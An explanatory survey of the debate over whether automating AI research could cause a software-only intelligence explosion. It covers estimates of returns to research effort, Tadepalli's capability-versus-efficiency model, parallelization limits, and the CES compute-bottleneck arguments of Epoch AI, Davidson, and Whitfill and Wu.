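Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion but still expect AI to cause explosive economic growth. They think better AI depends on growing supplies of compute and data, which extra research effort can't replace. They expect growth to speed up as AI takes over work across the whole economy and the proceeds pay for more chips and AI.

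In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. Most of these skeptics accept the direction but differ in how much of the predicted speed they reject.

Of the skeptics, Lambert rejects the most of the proponents' case. In 2025 Lambert predicted a great deal of progress but not "an obvious acceleration," and in September 2026 described AI as closer to "a tool to sustain progress in the face of exponential costs." Lambert expects designing and running experiments to become ten times faster soon, but doesn't think people will form hypotheses or build understanding ten times faster, so the overall pace would rise much less. Lambert would reconsider if there were a foundational breakthrough that took real imagination, and allows that AI companies may already have made one in private.

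Naam is close to this position, but bases it on current measurements and expects "incredibly rapid" progress compared with nearly any other technology. Narayanan denies that automation would necessarily bring acceleration, which leaves room for it to happen. He also regards full self-improvement as a more important target for regulation than a company's compute use, which would make little sense if self-improvement were impossible.

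Garicano and Imas find that progress has already accelerated, and dispute only that it will run away. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect acceleration, but not from software alone. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes with approval, mainly disputes the timing. He expects no superintelligence within eight years, but thinks things will move so fast that the people who predicted it will seem to have been right.

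François Chollet, who specializes in measuring AI's abilities, conjectured that intelligence has diminishing returns, according to Noahpinion, so AI could become much more intelligent and achieve only a little more. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that philosophers have defended rapid self-improvement with growth assumptions they haven't adequately supported. If that is right, some well-known arguments for an explosion fail, but an explosion could still happen.

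### The undecided

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider an explosion plausible but think the existing data are too weak to settle the question, so they call for experiments. For example, when Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to company data from 2014 to 2024, they got conflicting results.

In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Developers could run short of data, of compute for training or running models, or of experiments. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms, or at R&D in general, without improving much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these "overwhelming," and they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities." Naam uses the same model to argue that the loop is too weak today. The two views are compatible, because a weak loop now doesn't rule out a strong one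 later. Naam and the economists differ mainly in how much weight they put on present measurements.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's posts on the blog Noahpinion, is also agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, even without one. Whitfill and Cunningham care about the answer because METR needs capability forecasts to assess risk. They are least certain about the relationship in their model that determines how much an increase in AI capability would speed up algorithmic progress.

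## Do better ideas arrive faster than they get harder to find?

Both sides accept that AI software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easier ideas. They disagree about whether an automated workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. In the standard model, the answer depends on r, the returns to research effort, which researchers have tried to estimate from the history of AI and neighboring fields.

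### Estimating r from past progress

While people do the research, the standard model makes software's percentage growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where E is research effort and A is software quality. If effort grows steadily, software growth settles at the rate where the two terms cancel out. This happens when λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives:

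r = λ/β = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

Suppose software doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. Then r is 2. An automated workforce that doubled whenever software did would grow twice as fast as needed to maintain that pace, so progress would accelerate.

Forethought's roughest estimate covers algorithms of every kind. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Forethought warns against relying on this figure. It also collected estimates of r for narrower fields, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. The estimate for computer vision, which it considers more relevant to leading AI systems, is 1.4.

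Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI, using published figures for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the number of papers in each subfield as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

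Knowing the number to within a factor of three isn't precise enough here, because the model behaves in opposite ways on either side of 1. The computer-vision data are consistent with both behaviors. With λ set to 1, the bottom of the interval implies that each doubling of software takes 29% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes ten times as long as the first. At the top of the interval, each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, so the tenth takes a twenty-sixth as long as the first. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is just above it.

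Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of effort, which uses OpenAI's own inputs since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured growth on a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 a year means doubling every year. On this scale OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 a year and its spending on compute by about 1.3. From the company's budget they guessed that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds of the weight:

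growth of research effort = (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

They estimate that software efficiency grows roughly threefold a year, which is a natural-log growth rate of 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, already slightly below 1.

With compute fixed and σ equal to 1, r is multiplied by labor's share of spending, about a third, which reduces 0.96 to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill also divide their estimates from paper counts by three, which brings every central value below 1. The highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, although the upper end of the interval for language models stays just above 1.

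The speed of software progress is very uncertain. In a later post, Epoch AI reports estimates whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Using tenfold in the calculation from OpenAI's inputs raises r from about 1 to about 2, and the interval gives a range of 0.6 to 3.4. After the threefold cut for compute, the central figure is about 0.7. Faster software progress therefore helps the proponents' case a good deal, but not enough to cancel the cut.

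### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply after full automation, without the cut for compute. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Software's growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39, because λ − β = 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

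For growth to become ten times as fast, software has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. The total time is:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late, though. Nine doublings would take about 40 months at today's pace, so progress over the whole 17 months would average only a little more than twice today's speed.

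The example leaves out limits from compute and data, and it assumes that r stays the same while software improves about 500-fold. It also leaves out training time. The ninth doubling would last about two weeks, while a large training run can now take three months or more. But the example is too slow in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and ignores the immediate speedup from adding millions of automated researchers. If the first doubling took one month, as Forethought thinks it might, the 17 months would shrink to about four.

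The λ of 1.40 is also a problem, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, even though researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They have too little data to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right. The ratio may be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but the speed of acceleration depends on λ − β. If r stays at 1.39, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, and lowering it to 0.5 lengthens them to about 44.

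### Two conditions instead of one

All these estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because research includes tasks that a weak researcher can't do at all. If none of a thousand students can spot the flaw in an experiment, adding another thousand may not help.

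Tadepalli, who works at the AI governance research group GovAI, therefore separates AI's capability from its efficiency. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks that must all get done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on the tasks it can do per unit of inference compute, taking into account the quality of that work. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other.

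If only efficiency improves, AI gets ever faster at the tasks it can already do, but progress still has to wait for the people who do the rest, which economists call a Baumol effect. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to do all of it. The automated workforce never grows, so it can't make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labor. Tadepalli estimates that research labor at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 on the logarithmic scale. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli averages four estimates, with half the weight on the first and a sixth on each of the others. The last column shows r calculated from each estimate alone.

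| What the estimate measures | Efficiency growth per year (logarithmic) | Weight | Return if used alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, without hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for image recognition at a fixed level | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
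| Only the training gains that are equally large at every scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 0.92, so the efficiency return is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. A fall of only about 6% would bring it down to 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which works out at 0.94 a year and supports the average. But the estimate in the last row of the table would rule out an explosion by itself, and whether it is the right one to use depends on how much software progress requires growing training runs.

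Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's data on how long its tasks take people suggest that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to growth in training compute. The capability return is then:

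(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.31 measures how work is spread across tasks of different lengths, and 1.93 is the yearly growth of time horizons. The 0.39 is 1 − σ, where σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Tadepalli reports the result as 3.45.

To allow for uncertainty in all these inputs, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. The median capability return was lower in the simulations, at 2.01, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The 95% interval for the efficiency return was 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return exceeded 1 in 85% of simulations and the efficiency return did in 56%. An explosion occurred in the 49% of simulations where both exceeded 1. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one.

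Efficiency seems the more likely obstacle, as it had the lower return in 80% of simulations. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion happened in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

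By contrast, learning exactly how fast time horizons are growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because in this model faster growth mostly adds to a capability return that is already high enough. Time horizons get a lot of attention in this debate, but people who want to know whether an explosion is coming would learn more from the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance.

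The model has large gaps. It leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% figure applies to a world where testing ideas never limits progress. In the model, people always do some of the research, so it doesn't cover full automation. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would treat this only as an efficiency gain on that task.

The capability figure also relies on thin data. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured human times take more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so time horizons could overstate how much research AI can take over. Still, there is some room for error, because Tadepalli's lowest value for the spread of task lengths, 0.52 instead of 1.31, would reduce the capability return only to about 1.4.

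Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, which doesn't require full automation either. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable and so more useful in research. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1% through these two effects combined.

To apply the test, they measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They find that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been roughly 9% per point. People still do much of the work, so this estimate doesn't rule out an r above 1 after full automation.

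### Which way the measurements err

Since r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, the estimate will be too low if researchers underestimate software growth or overestimate effort growth, and too high if they make the opposite mistakes. Some of the known faults in the estimates make r too low, and others make it too high.

The number of papers is a weak measure of effort because it counts a minor paper and a breakthrough equally. (Chan and colleagues describe Ho and Whitfill's measure as the number of unique authors, which has similar problems.) If the average researcher became less productive as the field grew, real effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

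Ideas also spill over between fields. Language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision research, but a count of language papers omits that research. The omission biases the estimate of r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the research counted. The estimate is too low if the missing research grew more slowly, and too high if it grew faster.

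Ho and Whitfill calculate r from OpenAI's inputs. They think academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, in which case including academics would raise r. The correction would be small if ideas from outside the companies are less useful, which they say is possible because nobody knows whether those ideas work at the scale of the largest models.

Most estimates of software progress also miss much of the gain from post-training, which multiplies the gain from pretraining. If better pretraining makes software three times as efficient each year and better post-training adds another factor of three, the combined gain is a factor of nine. That doubles the logarithmic growth rate and therefore r. But Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. The one yearly figure it lists, a factor of three from Anthropic, is an informal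 estimate given without reasoning.

Forethought guessed that post-training and faster ways of running models could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. The upper part of its range of 1 to 4 depends heavily on these guesses. The omissions do seem to make r too low, but nobody has measured by how much.

Other faults make estimates of r too high. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the gain looks like better software even though it also depended on the compute used to train the larger model. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which can exaggerate progress, though Epoch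 AI thinks this effect is modest.

The difference between training and inference could make r higher or lower than estimated. Most published estimates measure how much compute developers need to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much they need to run one. Tadepalli's figures for the two are fairly close, at 0.99 and 1.17 a year. But developers can reduce the compute a model needs to run by using more to train it. Cutting inference compute by a factor of ten this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which would be hard to find if the supply of chips were fixed. Inference compute might therefore fall more slowly than it has in the past.

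The most serious problem for the proponents' case is that all these data come from years when compute was growing fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent software progress may result from that growth, partly because some algorithms give large gains only at large scale. If so, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. Compute growth would by definition stop in a software-only explosion, whereas the gains behind the corrections that raise r would probably continue.

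### How many researchers can work at once

Even a perfect estimate of r might not settle the question, because the standard model sets no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as many make it a hundred times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. A factory with twice the inputs can make and sell twice as much by doing everything twice, but two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

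Trammell gives the example of making a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. At any moment, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the ability to use them all at once.

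In the earlier example with an r of 2, 200 AI researchers finish the 141 researcher-years of work needed for the second doubling in 8.5 months. If only 160 of them can work usefully at once, the work takes about 10.6 months. Progress still accelerates if this pattern continues, but more slowly. If only 141 can, the work takes 12 months, as long as the first doubling, and progress continues at a steady pace. With fewer than 141, progress slows down even though r is 2.

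Trammell describes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusions about r hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion from software alone, so Trammell's argument can only make the requirements for an explosion stricter.

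Past data can't easily show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them together. If so, the ceiling had little effect on the history people use to estimate r, but it could start to matter if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold.

Trammell expects two limits on AI research. First, experiments take time because many of their calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't make each one finish sooner. Second, a million AI researchers would have to coordinate by coming up with different plans, learning from each other's results and combining their work.

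AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but expects some limits to remain. For now, copies of one model also share the same biases, which Trammell calls a severe limitation. For example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size.

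Ord describes one such path. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the research, the time between AI generations shrinks and growth accelerates. Since that time is very unlikely to reach zero, growth then settles at a much faster exponential rate, and later slows as software nears its limits.

Trammell still thinks that automating R&D will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because AI systems could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Trammell mainly objects to forecasts that rely on r alone, especially forecasts of timing. Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would need careful design because larger groups would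 use up the easy improvements sooner, so their progress could slow even if they worked together perfectly.

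## Can more thinking make up for a fixed supply of chips?

Trammell's limit comes from the difficulty of using many researchers at once, but skeptics more often point to the limited supply of chips. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works without testing it, and tests use compute. A larger workforce can design better tests and waste fewer of them, but eventually it gets as much as it can out of the chips. The pace of research then stops rising, and later falls because the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more tests than the last.

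Proponents accept most of this. They disagree with skeptics about how much faster research could get before the supply of chips limits it, and about whether better software would raise that limit.

### The ceiling in numbers

Forethought states the argument with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

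- Y is the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's.
- K is compute for experiments and L is research labor, also as multiples of today's.
- α (alpha) is the weight on compute. If it is 0.5, a 1% increase in either input now raises the pace by about 0.5%.
- ρ (rho) expresses how easily one input replaces the other. It is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A negative ρ means that σ is below 1.

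If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, so the labor term disappears and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, which is a σ of about 0.83, that limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

The table shows the pace for other values of ρ, with equal weights and no additional compute.

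| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | 100,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. Raising ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 lifts the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, and at zero there is no ceiling. But different values of ρ give similar speed-ups when labor has grown only a little, so early speed-ups are weak evidence of where the ceiling is. The twofold speed-up that Davidson infers for Anthropic takes 4 times the labor if ρ is 0 and 5.2 times if it is −0.4. Nobody can measure effective labor precisely enough to distinguish the two, so the speed-up fits a ceiling of 6, which is what ρ = −0.4 implies, about as well as it fits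 no ceiling.

Diminishing returns are a further obstacle to an explosion. If λ and β in the standard model are both 1, software's growth rate is Y divided by software's quality. If Y can't exceed 32, growth falls back to today's rate by the time software is 32 times better, and it keeps falling after that.

### The objection from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* put this objection to proponents in 2025. The essay accepts that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but calls that assumption most likely wrong. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. The match suggests that experiments matter, but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, it doesn't show how well researchers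 could manage without more of them.

There was no good estimate of σ for AI research, so the essay used one for labor and capital in US manufacturing, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated at 0.7 in 2014. Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end an explosion before software became ten times more efficient.

Davidson, who replied for Forethought in April 2025, couldn't tell where that last figure came from. One way to get close to it is to set λ and β to 1 again. A σ of 0.7 then gives a ceiling of about 5, so growth would return to today's rate by the time software was five times better.

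The essay also pointed out that programming tools had already automated much of the work of research without dramatically speeding it up. METR's more recent findings at Anthropic weaken that evidence, and even in 2025 it was more about how research tasks depend on each other than about how research depends on chips. Epoch AI didn't rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research, but argued that, with so little evidence, people should treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default.

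### Davidson's replies

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100, but gives several reasons not to apply those estimates to AI research. ρ is hard to estimate even for factories. The estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the economists' estimates do leave out workers' ability, which matters much more in research than in most factory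 work.

Estimates of ρ over longer periods are also closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that producers who suddenly have more labor can't use it well at first, but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But they would have to test the new methods on the same chips, so it isn't clear that their thinking speed would determine how long the reorganization takes.

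In principle, enough AI researchers could simulate an experiment without running it by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. Nobody proposes doing this, and the example shows only that a fixed supply of chips wouldn't set a hard limit on research progress if labor were unlimited.

Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low to believe. A company with unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early, optimize every layer of its software and come up with much better ideas. Some of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. After discussing them with AI researchers, Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. This is a judgment about nearly the same quantity the formula is supposed to predict, so a skeptic can disagree with it. Davidson says that response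 is worth exploring.

Proponents also reply that the formula assumes every route to better AI needs more compute. Some routes may not, such as building better tools around existing models or having AI systems generate their own training data. The objection holds only if compute limits every route, because one that uses little compute would be enough for an explosion.

Proponents reply that researchers need experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments can therefore grow along with research labor, even if the supply of chips is fixed.

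A skeptic can answer that experiments are useful only if they are close in size to the largest training runs, say 1% as large, and that better software doesn't increase how many of those a company can afford. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow. One commenter on Davidson's post objected that a company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run. Its spending on experiments would then have grown as fast as its spending per model, so steady progress would not be surprising. Davidson believes that companies scaled their largest runs faster than their total compute, but isn't confident.

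Davidson estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of an explosion of at least five orders of magnitude despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. Davidson argues that the exact value of ρ within that range makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This slightly understates the difference, since the results in the table already vary threefold, from 10 to 32, with 1,000 times the labor. However, even the lower figure would be a drastic change.

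Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary companies lead to similar values of ρ. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labor as NormalCorp, and its researchers are also better. Based on the amount of labor alone, the formula gives a ρ of about −0.24 for Greenblatt's speed-up of 10 and about −0.12 for his speed-up of 20. Counting the better researchers as additional labor would make both values more negative. This shows that Greenblatt's forecast is compatible with a real compute bottleneck, but it isn't independent support for Davidson, because it only converts Greenblatt's intuition about speed-ups into the terms of Davidson's intuition about ρ.

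Compute could also become more limiting as an explosion proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the feedback loop to weaken as scarce inputs run short, so AI progress might sustain its own acceleration only for a while. They consider even a temporary acceleration notable.

### What the past growth in compute implies

Another commenter made the same historical argument as Greenblatt and Lifland against low substitution, but also compared compute with labor. The commenter said that compute for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since 2012, while labor at the leading edge of AI had varied by three or perhaps four. If neither input can replace the other well, such an uneven change should have made one of them nearly useless at some point.

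With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights on compute and labor today, the CES formula implies that doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by only about 1%. This assumes that 2012 had 10^8 times less compute and 10^3.5 times less labor than today. If companies bought the cheapest combination of inputs, compute's share of spending should also have fallen from about 98% in 2012 to 50% today as compute became more plentiful. The commenter thought the share had clearly not fallen.

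The comment also included a version of the slow-thinking aliens, in which a single slow researcher, Bob, has all of today's chips. Bob concludes from the formula that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold. Davidson answered that the formula with equal weights applies only when more of either input would help. Bob would have no use for more chips, so he couldn't start from equal weights. Real companies pay very high salaries and their researchers ask for more compute, which suggests that more of either input would help now.

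Davidson accepted the historical objection to the simple formula, and took it as further reason to think ρ is above −0.2. But the objection is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has not grown by eight orders of magnitude, and Davidson guessed that it had fallen slightly over the decade. Effective labor might have grown about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If labor and compute each started with a weight of 50% and ρ is −0.4, that tenfold increase would reduce labor's weight to 28%. Compute would have become more of a bottleneck, but researchers would still have been useful, which Davidson found roughly realistic. Companies would also have had to keep buying more compute to run the same number of experiments, which fits their behavior.

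Researchers can therefore read the same history as strong evidence against a bottleneck or as compatible with one, depending on whether they count compute or experiments.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu found this split when they tried to measure σ directly. Their data consisted of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest combination of staff and research compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

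The first version of the estimate measures compute directly. It gives a σ of 2.58, so a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages would lead a company to use about 380 times as much compute per employee. The second version instead uses the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. This gives a σ of −0.10, which the model doesn't allow, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

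The answer depends on whether the input is measured as compute or as frontier-sized experiments, because their prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Buyers do that when they can easily replace the other input with the cheaper one, so compute and labor look like substitutes. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something as its price rises probably can't easily replace it, so experiments and labor look like strong complements.

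Whitfill and Wu lean toward the second version. They argue that if the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes the estimate completely. They acknowledge that this test isn't conclusive, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

The data are too weak to decide between them, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version divides research compute by training compute, so using a fixed ratio effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio did change. The second version's almost perfect fit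 to the data, with an R² of 0.98, is poor evidence in its favor, because they calculated research compute from training compute, which puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

The other inputs have problems too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. One reader calculated that the method implies about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI over a period when the company spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that this wouldn't bias σ if the missing factor were unrelated to the relative price of labor and compute, but agreed that it should make people less certain. Another reader guessed that Anthropic would gain much more from additional researchers than from additional chips, although it spends more on chips. If so, companies don't choose the cheapest combination of the two, as the method assumes.

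Most of the robustness checks preserve the contrast between the two versions, but two weaken the case for easy substitution. The first version's estimate of σ falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onward, and its standard error is 0.67, so σ could easily be below 1. The estimate falls to 0.89 with an adjusted price of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, have since asked AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running models, which would replace the weakest number in the calculation. Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much software progress they make, which would avoid inferring σ from what companies buy.

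### If better software makes experiments cheaper

A σ below 1 doesn't necessarily rule out an explosion. Whitfill and Wu originally concluded that it nearly does. Their equation is:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here θ (theta) is a constant, K is research compute, and F combines it with labor L according to the CES formula. The exponent φ (phi) equals 1 − β in the standard model, so it is lower when ideas get harder to find more quickly. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

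- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, which is the same as r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1, where γ (gamma) is the weight on compute.
- If σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1.

The last condition is much harder to meet. With compute fixed, F can't rise above its ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are, so growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. If that were true, even a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

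Davidson objected that they had let better software multiply the researchers but not the experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. The equation should then be:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(A·K, A·N)^λ

N is the compute that runs the AI researchers. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever σ is. F therefore grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). That rate rises as A grows if φ + λ is above 1, so when λ is 1, φ only has to be above 0.

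Suppose φ is 0.3, λ is 1 and σ is 0.5. In Whitfill and Wu's version, the compute ceiling stops the acceleration. In Davidson's version, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 23%, and σ has no effect on whether there is an explosion. If λ were 0.5 instead, an explosion would require φ to be above 0.5. Davidson's correction therefore restores the original condition that r must exceed 1, but doesn't loosen it.

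Whitfill and Wu agreed with the point and noticed that it also undermined their finding of easy substitution. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, then the effective price of compute fell faster than they had assumed, and companies' purchases responded less to price than they had estimated. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, they got a σ of 0.89, the same as in the adjusted-price check. The correction removes much of the evidence for a high σ, but it also makes a high σ less necessary for a software-only explosion.

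Davidson's case requires the compute needed for each experiment to fall about as fast as the compute needed to run each AI researcher. Most experiments involve training models, and software might improve training efficiency and running efficiency at different rates. When σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly limits progress. An explosion then needs sufficient returns in both kinds of efficiency, unless progress on the AI researchers' own efficiency could explode with a fixed amount of research. Training and running efficiency seem to have improved at fairly similar rates in recent years, which helps Davidson's case, but compute was also growing in those years. The two uses also compete for the same chips, and Tadepalli leaves the question of how a company would divide them to future research.

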